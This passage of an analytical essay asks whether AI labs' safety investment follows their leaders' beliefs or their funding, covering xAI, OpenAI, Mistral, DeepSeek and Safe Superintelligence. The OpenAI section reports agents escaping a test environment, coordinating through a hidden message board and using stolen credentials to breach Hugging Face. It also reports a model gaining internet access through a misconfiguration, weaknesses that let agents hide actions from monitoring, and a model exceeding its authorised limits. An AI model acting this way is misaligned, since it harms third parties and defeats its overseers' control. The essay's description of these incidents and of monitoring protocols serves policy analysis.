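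By December 2025 SpaceX had set aside $530 million for possible losses in court, partly because of complaints about Grok's sexualised images, according to *SpaceX Listed Grok's 'Spicy' Mode as a Risk in Its IPO Filing*. That is about 4% of what the AI segment spent on equipment and buildings that year. Lawsuits on this scale give a company that is spending so heavily to catch up only a weak incentive to invest in safety, although losing the European market would be a much stronger one.

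At least one investor group, SOC Investment Group, objected that the filing did not mention Musk's plan to rebuild xAI, according to Bloomberg's *SpaceX IPO Filing Draws Investor Scrutiny Over xAI Omissions*. The group asked whether SpaceX should reduce the value of xAI in its accounts after so many staff had left. It was worried about xAI's financial value, and xAI could lose a safety team without losing much of that value.

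### Why the warnings have not led to investment

Musk may not mean what he says. If so, he would likely warn about AI when it helps him and avoid making sacrifices to act on his warnings. The 2023 letter and his three-word endorsement of Amodei both fit this well. According to the Future of Life Institute, xAI has also committed to deploying AI for the military "without ideological constraints". Anthropic, by contrast, lost a Pentagon contract over the limits it set.

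But Musk's warnings began nine years before he founded xAI, and insincerity does not explain his early gift or his support for SB 1047. If he were insincere, he would also have done more for appearances. Keeping a few safety researchers, publishing model cards on time and returning the institute's survey would have cost very little and made his warnings more believable.

He could instead be worried but doubt that standard safety work helps. Leaders have a reason to fund safety work only if they believe both that the danger is real and that the spending would reduce it. Suppose one leader thinks there is a 20% chance of catastrophe and that a safety programme would remove a hundredth of it, lowering the risk by 0.2 percentage points. Another leader puts the chance at only 5% but expects the same programme to halve it, lowering the risk by 2.5 points. The less worried leader has more than twelve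 times as much reason to fund the programme.

If this explanation is right, Musk should resist content filters and spend money on his own alternative. The evidence supports the first prediction. He has attacked content restrictions for years, and a former employee's claim that he equates safety with censorship matches his public statements. The evidence counts against the second. If he regarded truthfulness as humanity's protection, xAI should lead research on honest AI and refuse to release a model that often lies under pressure. But the institute found no strategy for existential safety at xAI, and the company's threshold for lying is close to 50%. Doubts about filters also don't explain why xAI tested so little for dangerous abilities, since testing a model doesn't restrict what it can say.

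The remaining possibility is that Musk is worried but puts catching up first. He would then argue that the danger depends on who builds powerful AI, and that a cautious lab in last place protects nobody. In August 2026 he gave a reason why his company had to build powerful AI before others did, though Landymore (2026) could make no sense of it in *Elon Musk Just Said Something About AI That's Literally Incomprehensible*. If this explanation is right, we would expect hurried releases, late paperwork and a willingness to slow down if everybody else does. The launch of Grok 4 a day after the Hitler episode fits, as does Musk's emphasis on speed when he reorganised the company. The Decoder reported that former staff were frustrated by Grok's failure to catch up. Musk's support for Amodei's call also makes more sense on this view, because a general slowdown would give xAI time to close the gap.

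xAI's effort to catch up with its rivals best explains its missing tests and late documents, while Musk's dislike of filters better explains the image scandal. Neither fully explains why xAI's safety work is so thin. Anthropic also argues that careful developers need to be at the frontier, yet it gives about 6% of its research computing to safety. It also employed safety researchers from the start, even though it was far behind OpenAI in its early years. A leader who wants to build the most advanced AI first for safety reasons needs some way to make it safe, and Musk has offered little beyond the hope that the AI will find people interesting.

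## OpenAI, where the funding changed and the chief executive stayed

Sam Altman and Elon Musk co-chaired OpenAI when it started in 2015. Musk left in 2018, and Altman became chief executive in 2019. Altman has led the lab ever since, apart from five days in November 2023. Over the same period, the lab's money came first from donors, then from Microsoft and other investors with capped returns, and finally from ordinary shareholders. If leaders' beliefs drive safety investment, OpenAI's should have held fairly steady unless Altman's views changed, but if funding drives it, it should have changed with each new source of money.

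### Three kinds of money

OpenAI began as a nonprofit in 2015. Its backers pledged $1 billion, but by 2019 it had received only about $130 million in donations. The founders chose a nonprofit partly because they feared AI. They thought a nonprofit could be trusted with AGI more than a profit-seeking company such as Google, according to Axios' *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit* (2024). Earlier in 2015, Altman had written on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival. In 2017 he said OpenAI was a nonprofit because "we don't ever want to be making decisions to benefit shareholders". Opponents of the lab's later restructuring quoted this remark in Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter*.

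Donations could not pay for the chips that large models needed. In March 2019 OpenAI set up a for-profit company under the nonprofit's control and capped investors' returns. The first investors could get back at most 100 times their money, and anything beyond that belonged to the nonprofit. Hardly any investment returns that much, so the cap would matter only if OpenAI succeeded spectacularly. Microsoft invested $1 billion in July 2019 and reportedly another $10 billion in January 2023.

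Microsoft's money did not lead Altman to say less about the danger of AI. In January 2023 he described the worst outcome as "lights out for all of us". That spring he signed the statement on extinction risk and suggested to US senators that the government should license powerful models. He also wrote a post on superintelligence with OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever. They expected superintelligence to be more powerful than any technology yet created, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI bosses share some thoughts on how to control a superintelligence*.

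The third stage took longer to settle. In May 2025 OpenAI dropped its plan to release the company from the nonprofit's control, after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. In October 2025 the company became a public benefit corporation with no cap on returns. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept about 26% of the shares and the right to appoint the directors, while Microsoft held about 27%. The attorneys general required that the directors consider only the mission on safety and security matters, and that a committee of the Foundation be able to halt a release. Shareholders therefore gained a larger claim on the profits but lost, at least on paper, any claim on safety decisions. Almost the same people sit on the boards of the company and the Foundation, which weakens this arrangement.

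Altman was most optimistic during this restructuring. In May 2025, two years after proposing licences, he told senators that requiring companies to get government approval before releasing powerful models would be disastrous for America's lead. Altman (2026) was more guarded in *Our principles*, writing that a future of widespread flourishing was "not guaranteed". By 30 November 2026 he was calling for limits on how intelligent AI may become relative to people.

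Altman's statements about AI risk do not closely track OpenAI's funding. He sounded as worried in 2023, when OpenAI had billions from Microsoft, as he had in 2015, when it relied on donors, and he grew more worried in late 2026 while preparing to sell shares to the public. His tone softened when OpenAI was negotiating its restructuring and lobbying a government that disliked regulation, and hardened after OpenAI's own models broke into other companies. Funding may have influenced the remedies he favoured more, since a licensing scheme costs a company more once it has a large business to protect.

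### The board that dismissed Altman

Under the capped-profit structure, the nonprofit's board owed its duty to the mission, and OpenAI had warned investors that they would be wise to regard their money as a donation. Altman cited this arrangement as a safeguard, telling an audience in San Francisco in June 2023 that it was important that the board could fire him. He also said there that control of such powerful models would have to pass to everyone in the near future, according to Fast Company Middle East's *Sam Altman*.

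On 17 November 2023 four of the six directors fired Sam Altman, the chief executive, for not being "consistently candid" with them. The four were Sutskever, the technology executive Adam D'Angelo, the entrepreneur Tasha McCauley and the AI policy researcher Helen Toner. Microsoft had no seat on the board and heard the news only shortly before the public. Within three days it offered jobs to Altman, Brockman and any colleagues who wanted to follow them. More than 700 of roughly 770 employees threatened to leave, including Sutskever, who had voted for the dismissal. The directors could have kept their authority, but they would have had almost no staff left. They reinstated Altman, and only D'Angelo stayed on the board.

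This is close to what the strong version of the funding explanation predicts, since Microsoft gained its leverage by offering to hire the research team, without needing a vote. The employees had their own reasons, as many trusted Altman and the directors had explained very little. Employees were also about to sell some of their shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at around $86 billion, which the dismissal put at risk. Paying staff in shares had given them much the same interest as the investors.

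It is less clear that the dispute was about safety. A law firm that reviewed the events for OpenAI concluded in March 2024 that worries about product safety or the pace of development had not caused the dismissal. Toner later said that Altman had given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. The directors might have kept more staff on their side if they could have pointed to a specific dangerous model. But the episode showed that to stop such a model, the nonprofit's board would also need the consent of the employees and of the company that supplied the chips.

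### A fifth of the computing power

On 5 July 2023, four months before the dismissal, OpenAI made the largest public promise of safety investment that any lab had made. It announced a Superalignment team, led by Sutskever and Jan Leike, which would try to work out within four years how to control AI much smarter than people, and promised the effort "20% of the compute we've secured to date" over that period.

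OpenAI promised the team a fixed amount of computing power, one fifth of what the company had secured by July 2023, though many people remember the promise as 20% of OpenAI's computing power. Chips that OpenAI bought later would add to its total but not to the team's allotment, so the team's share would fall as the company grew.

The following figures are hypothetical. Suppose the company had secured 100 units of computing by July 2023, so that the pledge was worth 20 units, and gave the team 5 units a year. Suppose also that the company used 50 units in total in the first year and three times as many in each year after that.

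| Year of the pledge | Total computing used | Superalignment's allotment | Safety share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 5 | 10% |
| 2 | 150 | 5 | 3.3% |
| 3 | 450 | 5 | 1.1% |
| 4 | 1,350 | 5 | 0.4% |
| All four | 2,000 | 20 | 1% |

OpenAI could have kept its promise in full and still used only about 1% of its computing power for superalignment over the four years. The assumption that capacity triples each year is realistic, since Sarah Friar, the finance chief, wrote in January 2026 that OpenAI's capacity had roughly done so between 2023 and 2025. The pledge's wording also allowed the company to deliver most of the allotment in the last year, when it would be easiest to spare. Even so, the promised 20 units would have been a lot for a field that had never had much computing power.

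Fortune reported in May 2024, citing about half a dozen people, that OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips and that its allocation never came close to the promised 20%. Staff had also disagreed about what the pledge meant, including whether the team should get 5% a year or most of the computing power at the end. The sources were anonymous, but Leike said publicly that his team had sometimes struggled for computing power.

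Leike resigned that month, shortly after Sutskever. He said he had long disagreed with the leadership about the company's core priorities, until they reached a breaking point. He wanted OpenAI to put much more of its effort into preparing for its next models, including their security and monitoring, and complained that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", according to Axios. OpenAI dissolved the team the same week, ten months into its planned four years, and said it would integrate the work across its other research groups. Leike went to Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees had founded over similar disagreements.

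Altman replied that Leike was right and that OpenAI had a lot more to do. In a longer answer, he and Brockman wrote that there was "no proven playbook" for reaching AGI and that "empirical understanding" could guide them, according to Neowin's *Sam Altman and Greg Brockman issue response to Jan Leike's safety concerns*. Neowin took this to mean they would rather test safety on real products than prepare for a hypothetical future system. Axios similarly wrote that OpenAI's leaders had decided the safest course was to release AI to many people quickly, so that its flaws would be found.

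As with Musk, a leader who fears AI will spend on safety only if he also thinks the spending will help. Altman could sincerely have believed that releasing products would do more for safety than a team working on systems that did not exist yet. That belief was also convenient for a company with a popular product and too few chips. It does not explain why OpenAI promised the team computing power and then withheld it, and Altman and Brockman did not address this in their answer.

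Altman's stated belief and the source of OpenAI's money changed little between the pledge and the end of the Superalignment team. But over that period, ChatGPT's growth made every chip more valuable to the product teams, and Sutskever, Superalignment's most powerful backer, lost his board seat after voting to remove Altman. The pledge was a weak commitment because it depended on one executive's standing inside the company, however much money OpenAI raised.

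### The Hugging Face breach and the August pause

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face and four other services. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) reported that the agents had been working together for months, leaving notes for one another on a message board unknown to staff. The agents used stolen credentials and a previously unknown flaw in Hugging Face's servers, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. OpenAI took a week to notice, according to a Reuters report cited in Transformer's *The AI slowdown is coming*. Altman said on a podcast that it was the first security incident he had felt "very viscerally".

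OpenAI immediately stopped its most advanced models from running code or using internet tools in its research systems, then reviewed the affected projects one by one to decide which could safely restart. It announced a separate problem on 7 August. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI said it could not rule out that an upcoming model, Astra, had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity in its safety framework, the *Preparedness Framework*. A model at that level can find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. The framework requires strong safeguards for such a model during development, even if OpenAI never plans to release it.

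Eleven days later, OpenAI disclosed that it had paused reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned run of this kind was still on hold. According to Forlini, this was the first time OpenAI had paused any AI development over safety.

OpenAI also made a lasting change to how it monitors its models. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes detectors that inspect a model's internal activity as it produces each piece of text and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. If the investigators flag a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the safety, security and research teams have 30 minutes to show that it is a false alarm. Otherwise they are expected to pause the work.

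OpenAI estimates that this monitoring uses computing power equal to roughly 20% of the model use it covers. The match with the 2023 pledge is a coincidence, and the two percentages have different bases. If a quarter of research computing went to monitored work, for example, monitoring would add about 5% to the total. But the computing used for monitoring rises with the amount of monitored work, whereas the pledge would have become a smaller share of the total as OpenAI grew. Monitoring also has a narrower purpose, which is to help contain OpenAI's current models. The Superalignment team was meant to find out how to control much stronger ones.

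The pause did not hold back the next product. Altman said that OpenAI still expected to release new models soon and that the delay would affect later ones, according to 刘 (2026), in *急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周*. On 1 September OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra was its first model at the Critical level, and two days later it began releasing GPT-6 Astra to selected customers. OpenAI had added safeguards, so it may have followed its framework correctly, but the evidence of danger delayed its most dangerous model by weeks at most.

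### The September pause and the shelved model

Later in September, a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. In response, OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models. Brockman said the company had also paused a quarter of its production engineering projects during a security sprint and moved the engineers to securing its systems, according to Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover*.

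OpenAI then had teams of AI agents try to break out of their own restricted environments. The agents found several previously unknown flaws, including one in Brotli, a data compression tool that much of the internet uses. The Straits Times reported in *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) that OpenAI resumed training on 1 October with internet access barred. The Press Trust of India dated the model's escape to 20 September, so the pause lasted eleven days at most. Anthropic later announced a delay of at least six weeks in training its newest model.

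Outsiders would struggle to tell a genuine safety pause from a cover story for a training run that was going badly, which some online commentators suspected in August. But OpenAI's security problems were real. By late October it had informed more than 100 organisations of unauthorised activity by its agents. Earlier in 2026, METR and Redwood Research, another safety evaluator, had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, one of which could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had fixed all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

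On 28 September news came out that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, an upgrade it had planned to release in October. KTVU reported that the company's researchers had raised safety concerns and that OpenAI said it had to weigh the model's capability against its unauthorised behaviour. Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests. By December Gray Swan's tracker had results for a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, so customers probably waited about two months longer for an upgrade. They could still buy GPT-6 Astra, which limited the lost revenue.

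### Conviction, liability or spare money

OpenAI had no profits to cushion these delays. It had an operating loss of $12.3 billion on revenue of $6.7 billion in the second quarter of 2026, and the figures disappointed investors who wanted it to catch up with Anthropic, as 刘 reported. A lab that simply followed its investors' wishes would have been especially reluctant to pause that August.

OpenAI could still afford to pause for a while. It had recently bought back nearly $7 billion of its shares at a valuation of $852 billion, according to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team* (2026). Outside experts put the computing cost of investigating the Hugging Face attack at $4 million to $15 million, and OpenAI was losing about $135 million a day. The delay to research was a much larger expense, though a shortage of chips may have reduced it. Siddiqui's *OpenAI seizes on rogue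 AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (2026) reports that by 11 September Astra was so popular that OpenAI had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT plan. If OpenAI could move any chips from paused training to paying customers, it would recover some of the cost of the pause.

Investors' money therefore made short pauses possible but doesn't explain why OpenAI chose to pause. Legal and reputational danger explains the timing much better. Altman had warned about AI for eleven years without stopping a training run, then stopped one within weeks of his models breaking into other companies. *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), from Rep. Lieu's office, records that members of Congress called for hearings and others worked on an "AI Kill Switch" bill. A second break-in might also have ruined the stock-market listing OpenAI was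 preparing for, which could value the company at up to $1 trillion.

OpenAI told reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". That claim is partly fair, because OpenAI's framework required it to slow down once Astra might be at the Critical level. The Future of Life Institute criticised OpenAI for weakening its pause commitments, but the company honoured this one without waiting for rivals to do the same. It also had a legal reason to comply, because California's SB 53 lets the state fine a large developer that breaks its own framework. The maximum fine of $1 million per violation is tiny for a company of this size, but an official finding that OpenAI had ignored its safety rules would look very bad to investors reading its prospectus.

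The framework is still some evidence that beliefs drive safety investment. Most of it dates to 2023, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Dangers at this level were theoretical then, and the company could have written something vaguer. People at OpenAI who took those dangers seriously wrote down what the company would do, and three years later breaking that promise would have been embarrassing. Written rules can keep a belief influential after commercial pressure has grown much stronger.

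Employees also applied pressure. More than a thousand people at frontier AI companies, including senior executives at OpenAI, had signed a statement in July asking for international work on tools to pace AI development. Andrew Freedman, who heads the safety nonprofit Fathom, argued that even more of OpenAI's researchers would have left without the August pause, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). The threat of leaving, which staff had used in 2023 to save Altman's job, gave him a business reason to be careful in 2026, though he may have agreed with them anyway.

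The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra is harder to explain by outside pressure, because no authority had ordered it and rivals were still releasing models. It is the best evidence that safety concerns inside OpenAI could lead it to give up sales. But customers have little use for an agent that exceeds its instructions, and even a company with no fear of extinction would hesitate to sell one after the summer OpenAI had just had. The concerns came from OpenAI's researchers, so the decision is as much evidence of their beliefs as of Altman's.

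Altman's belief that AI is dangerous is probably sincere, but it conflicts with his strong wish to win. Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher who has spent a lot of time talking to Hassabis, Altman and Amodei, described all three as very competitive. In remarks quoted by Transformer, he said that each agrees AI could destroy the world, wants to be the first to build it, and thinks the world is safest if he is. A leader with these views could warn of catastrophe for a decade and still keep building AI until his own systems frightened him.

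His latest proposals fit this description. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, Altman and Brockman argued for shared limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence. They reasoned that people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned system if nobody could understand it. Developers would have to show that their safeguards were good enough before passing each new capability threshold. They wrote that if building superintelligence meant people losing control of what happens to them, OpenAI would prefer not to build it at all.

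OpenAI also said that its September pause had come at a "real competitive cost", according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). It promised to publish its models' progress on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, which rivals could use to judge how far ahead it is. Publishing this is a real but small sacrifice. Stopping at a threshold would be a larger one, but the proposal is designed so that rivals would have to stop too. The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* (2026) explained that shared standards would keep cautious labs from falling behind. Support for such standards could come from fear of AI, or from having just lost weeks of training and hoping that competitors would lose some too.

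### Who can overrule OpenAI's leaders

OpenAI has a Safety Advisory Group of senior safety staff that reviews whether a model's safeguards are adequate. It can recommend approving a release, testing further or adding stronger protections. The company's leaders make the final decision, according to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, and a board committee oversees their decisions. The procedure does not require Altman to follow advice to hold a model back.

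The Future of Life Institute recommends removing the leaders' power to override the group. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* qualifies the institute's grades by noting that it has long campaigned for aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk. But the Hugging Face breach supports another of the institute's recommendations to OpenAI. Using evidence gathered before the breach, the institute advised the company to evaluate a model's risks before using it widely internally. The model that attacked Hugging Face was an internal research prototype.

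Ending the override would have made little difference in August and September, when OpenAI's leaders chose to stop. It would matter if the advisers objected to an important model when there had been no recent break-in, OpenAI had a listing to protect and a rival was about to launch. Opponents could reply that someone has to weigh safety against other benefits, such as finding software flaws before criminals do, and that a chief executive is more accountable for that judgement than an internal committee.

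The change would also do less than it appears to, because the advisers are employees and the leaders decide who holds their jobs. Chen (2026) reports in *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization* that Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, left during a July 2026 reorganisation that put one executive in charge of both research and safety. Sandhini Agarwal, who had led the advisory group in 2025, has also left. The *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had also dissolved its Preparedness team, which tested for catastrophic risks. Dent (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team as part of a 'streamlining' process*, described this as part of a restructuring. OpenAI denied disbanding the team and said that strong leaders in each risk area now reported to Saachi Jain, its head of safety.

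A binding veto would therefore need protection for the people who hold it, such as fixed terms or a right to appeal directly to the Foundation's safety committee. Altman sat on an earlier version of that committee until September 2024. Zico Kolter, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, now chairs the committee, which has the formal power to halt a release against the wishes of Altman and the shareholders. If it ever uses that power, it will need the support of employees, which the directors who dismissed Altman lacked.

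## Mistral, DeepSeek and Safe Superintelligence

Of the labs covered so far, only Meta has a leader who doubts extreme risks, and it can fund its AI work from advertising profits. Mistral's leader is also a sceptic, but the company depends on investors. DeepSeek had no outside investors for a long time. Safe Superintelligence raised billions from investors before it had anything to sell.

### Why Mistral's leaders doubt the danger

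Arthur Mensch worked at DeepMind's Paris office for nearly three years before he co-founded Mistral in May 2023. DeepMind's leaders took the risk of human extinction from AI seriously, but he did not adopt their view. Al-Sibai's *Mistral CEO Says AI Companies Are Trying to Build God* quotes what he told the *New York Times* in 2024: "The whole AGI rhetoric is about creating God." He said that, as an atheist, he did not believe in AGI.

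Mistral's leaders have since changed their minds about what AI will be able to do. According to tportal's *Šef europskog AI diva proturječi Papi*, the chief scientist, Guillaume Lample, said in May 2026 that AGI or superintelligence would probably arrive very soon, and Mensch argued that Europe had to develop it for its own security. They can no longer dismiss the danger by saying such systems are far away, so they need another reason to think people will stay in control.

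In October 2026, Mensch told France Inter that AI is still software running on physical machines and that its operators can switch it off. He blamed the recent cases of agents exceeding their instructions on poor design and supervision, according to ABC Color's *Mistral AI alerta de riesgo de concentración en IA* (2026). He is partly right about supervision, since OpenAI's agents had used a message board that its staff didn't know about. But operators must notice a problem before they can switch anything off, and OpenAI took a week to notice the Hugging Face attack. The argument is even weaker for Mistral's own models, because customers can download them and run them on their own machines, where Mistral can't switch them off.

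In September Mensch called the American safety debate "a cover for the negligence" of his rivals and said that Mistral would not slow down (Constantin, 2026, *'A cover for the negligence'*). He wanted companies to concentrate on containing and monitoring their agents, according to *Arthur Mensch, PDG de Mistral AI, accuse les grandes entreprises mondiales*. That would count as safety investment, and a leader could fund it without believing that AI might cause human extinction.

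Like Mark Zuckerberg, Mensch worries more about concentrated power. He told France Inter that two or three companies could end up controlling a technology behind much of the world's economic growth. In February he said the real danger was AI's influence on how people think and vote, and called the extreme risks science fiction, according to Ta Nea's *«Η τεχνητή νοημοσύνη θα καθορίζει τον τρόπο που ψηφίζουμε»* (2026). These views suit a company that sells independence from American technology. His answer to Dario Amodei's call for a slowdown, "Don't pace", also suits Mistral, because a lab that is behind loses more from a pause than the leaders do. Because his opinions match his interests, his speeches alone can't show which came first.

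### Mistral's money and safety record

Mistral raised €3 billion in September 2026 at a valuation of more than €21 billion. Samsung led the round, which also included the chip-equipment maker ASML, Nvidia, the Grand Duchy of Luxembourg and the American venture firm Andreessen Horowitz, according to Mistral AI's *Making sovereign, open-weight AI the technology frontier*. In the announcement, Mistral promised customers control over their data, models and computing power, and did not mention catastrophic risk.

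Mistral is small next to its American rivals. It expects its annual recurring revenue to exceed $1 billion in 2026, according to Mint's *Mistral’s €3 billion open AI bet*. OpenAI raised $122 billion in March that year, and Anthropic raised $65 billion in a single round in May, according to Outlook Business' *China’s AI Start-Up DeepSeek Closes $7.4 Bn Funding Round*. A smaller budget limits how much safety research Mistral can do but does not explain why it has no safety framework, since a few people could write one. Anthropic published its first in 2023, when it was far smaller.

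Mistral came last in the AI Safety Index, with an F in every domain except information sharing, where it got a D-. The Future of Life Institute wrote that its leadership "consistently downplays" frontier risk and had no strategy for keeping advanced AI under control. Some of that criticism concerns what Mensch says, but the institute also told Mistral to improve its weak results on safety benchmarks, which depend on how its models behave. The reviewers also found little or no testing for dangerous capabilities to assess. If Mensch thinks poor supervision causes the incidents, his company should be doing well on testing.

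Mistral did not answer the institute's survey, so the size of any safety team is unknown. European regulators may know more than the public. Mistral has signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, according to the encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. Companies that follow the code's safety chapter must give the EU's AI Office a report on each model and manage four risks by default, including loss of control, which Mistral's chief executive calls science fiction. They must also have a safety framework, according to *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk for the research organisation FAR.AI.

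The EU's safety duties apply to models that pose "systemic risks", which the EU currently defines by the computing used in training, as CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains. The threshold is 10²⁵ operations, or ten trillion trillion. Mensch says that Mistral Large 4 needed a fraction of the computing that some competitors used. A lab that trains its models with less computing may stay under the threshold and avoid the duties. Mistral will find that harder as it spends its new money on the "bigger and faster models" that Mensch has promised. If it then publishes a framework while he still dismisses extreme risk, the law will explain that better than his beliefs do, as it did for Meta.

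### DeepSeek after its hedge fund years

DeepSeek began in 2023 as an offshoot of High-Flyer, a Chinese hedge fund that Liang Wenfeng had co-founded, and the fund's profits paid for its work. It resembled a parent-funded lab, except that Liang controlled both companies. He held nearly 90% of DeepSeek before its first outside funding round in June 2026, according to Mint's *DeepSeek becomes China’s most valuable AI startup after over $7.4 billion fundraise*.

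Liang supplied about $3 billion of the $7.4 billion raised in that round. Most of the other investors had to put their money into a partnership he manages, with no votes and no right to sell for five years. The exception was a state-backed AI fund, which invested about $150 million directly and kept its voting rights, as reported in The Decoder's *DeepSeek takes outside money for the first time*. By late October DeepSeek was completing a second round of about $15 billion, with the battery maker CATL and the internet company Tencent among the largest investors, according to The Standard's *DeepSeek wrapping up $15 billion fundraising to fuel AI race*. DeepSeek had also hired a bank to prepare for a stock-market listing.

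DeepSeek therefore now has outside investors, though Liang has kept more control than most founders who raise this much. Some investors have already pressed him to find more ways to charge users. They can't outvote him, but he will have to consider their opinion of the company if he wants to raise money again or sell shares to the public.

DeepSeek is a useful test of the funding explanation because the AI Safety Index stopped collecting evidence on 3 June, at the start of the month in which DeepSeek completed its first funding round. DeepSeek's F grade therefore reflects years in which Liang had a profitable backer, hardly any other shareholders and no outside investors demanding growth. If such funding were enough to produce safety work, DeepSeek should have done more of it. The Future of Life Institute instead found no safety framework, governance structure or whistleblowing policy.

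Liang's beliefs about the danger are much less clear, and he gives very few interviews. Before the June round he told investors that he would put basic research and AGI ahead of short-term profit and continue to release open models. These promises show ambition and patience, but he could have made them whether he feared AGI or thought it harmless. DeepSeek does little visible safety work, but inferring from this that he is unworried would be circular when the question is whether leaders' beliefs affect safety investment.

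DeepSeek has published some safety tests. In a 2025 *Nature* article on its R1 model, the company rated the model's built-in safety as moderate, and better when DeepSeek ran it behind a separate filter. Its researchers were unusually frank in acknowledging that users could trick R1 into giving workable instructions for making explosives, and that further training could remove its protections. But anyone can download R1 and run it without the filter. DeepSeek released a larger open model, V4, in April 2026, and the index's reviewers gave its risk assessment an F.

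Chinese law accounts for part of DeepSeek's safety work. Since 2023, companies have had to complete a security assessment and register with the authorities before offering the public a chatbot that could influence opinion. The required tests focus heavily on banned political content, discrimination and personal data. A company can pass them without finding out whether its model could help build a weapon or could escape its developer's control. The institute wrote that DeepSeek's rating largely reflects this regulatory environment and that leaving existential safety entirely to the government amounts to "complete passivity".

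The law can't explain the differences among Chinese labs, though, because Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud work under the same rules as DeepSeek and scored nearly twice as high. The reviewers gave both labs some credit for having dedicated safety teams. Like DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud didn't answer the institute's survey, so its higher score isn't a reward for cooperating. DeepSeek had the money for a dedicated safety team and an owner free to create one, but it has published nothing showing that he did.

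### Safe Superintelligence and its investors

Ilya Sutskever founded Safe Superintelligence (SSI) in June 2024, a month after leaving OpenAI. He had led OpenAI's Superalignment team and lost his board seat after voting to dismiss Sam Altman. This history makes his fear of AI more credible than public statements alone would, although he also had personal disagreements with Altman.

SSI said in its founding statement that it would have one product, a safe superintelligence, and that its business model would protect its work from short-term commercial pressure. It also said it would advance capabilities as fast as possible while making sure that safety stayed ahead.

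Investors accepted these terms. In 2025, when SSI had only about 20 employees, they invested about $2 billion at a valuation of $30 billion, six times its valuation the previous September, according to JNS's *Israel-raised pioneer’s Safe Superintelligence startup raises $2b*. In July 2026 Nvidia took a substantial stake, which SSI said would let it increase its computing power tenfold within a year, as reported in Dina's *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute* (2026). By late August SSI had raised $7 billion in total, according to Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026).

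Investors may have been paying mainly for Sutskever's talent. JNS called him the main reason venture capitalists were investing. James Cham, an investor who had not put money into SSI, described the attraction as a very risky chance to back someone who might change the world. Exame's *Nvidia investe na startup mais secreta da IA* (2026) reports that Nvidia saw some of SSI's secret research before investing. In the remarks Exame quotes, Nvidia's chief executive praised Sutskever's breakthroughs in modern AI and Sutskever said his research was worth scaling up, but neither mentioned safety.

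SSI has said little else about its research beyond Sutskever's remark, reported in The Insider's *Nvidia вложила несколько миллиардов долларов в ИИ-стартап экс-научного директора OpenAI Ильи Суцкевера*, that it concentrates on overlooked aspects of how the human brain works. Outsiders would see the same short website, the same valuation and the same absence of products whether SSI gave half its computing power to safety research or none. The funding is good evidence that a safety promise does not deter investors, but it is no evidence of how much SSI invests in safety.

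SSI's secrecy could be a precaution, because publishing a new method might help less careful labs build superintelligence first. Secrecy also protects a commercial advantage and prevents other labs from using any safety techniques SSI discovers. Even full accounts might not show how much of SSI's work counts as safety. If the company is trying to design AI that is safe from the start, the same experiment could count as both safety work and capability work. SSI could claim a safety share close to 100%, while Dean and Larsen's stricter counting rule could put it close to zero.

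The income SSI gives up by not selling anything is easier to observe, but hard to estimate. Declining to sell a finished model is a real sacrifice, but a company still looking for a method that works has little to sell, and avoiding products also leaves its small staff free for research. SSI avoids pressure from customers by depending entirely on investors, and ten times as much computing power will presumably force it to raise money from them again sooner.

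SSI may not keep its promise to release no early products. Globes reported in August 2026 that the company could be about to unveil a model. In a November 2025 podcast interview, Sutskever said he now placed more importance on releasing AI gradually, so that people could see what it can do. This is close to Altman's argument for releasing products early. The argument may be right, but it would also be convenient for a company that needed revenue.

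### Two labs with the same kind of investors

Mistral and SSI are both venture-funded and share two backers, Nvidia and Andreessen Horowitz. Mensch calls extreme risk science fiction, while Sutskever put the safety of superintelligence into his company's name. These investors evidently don't insist on a particular view of AI risk, so neither founder can easily claim that venture capital forced his strategy on him.

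Mistral's and SSI's strategies have differed about as much as their founders' beliefs would suggest. Mistral sells models to more than 125 large companies and intends to speed up, whereas SSI went at least two years without a product. If forgone revenue is the measure, SSI has probably invested more in safety, and the difference in beliefs is the natural explanation. But the two labs look alike in their published safety frameworks and test results, because neither has published much. Their leaders hold opposite views, so this similarity is what we would expect if funding drove safety investment.

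Even this comparison is imperfect. ASML is both an investor in Mistral and a customer, and it needs models that work now. SSI's backers are betting on a discovery and can wait longer. If SSI releases a model, outsiders will be able to test its work for the first time and see whether any safety results accompany the release.

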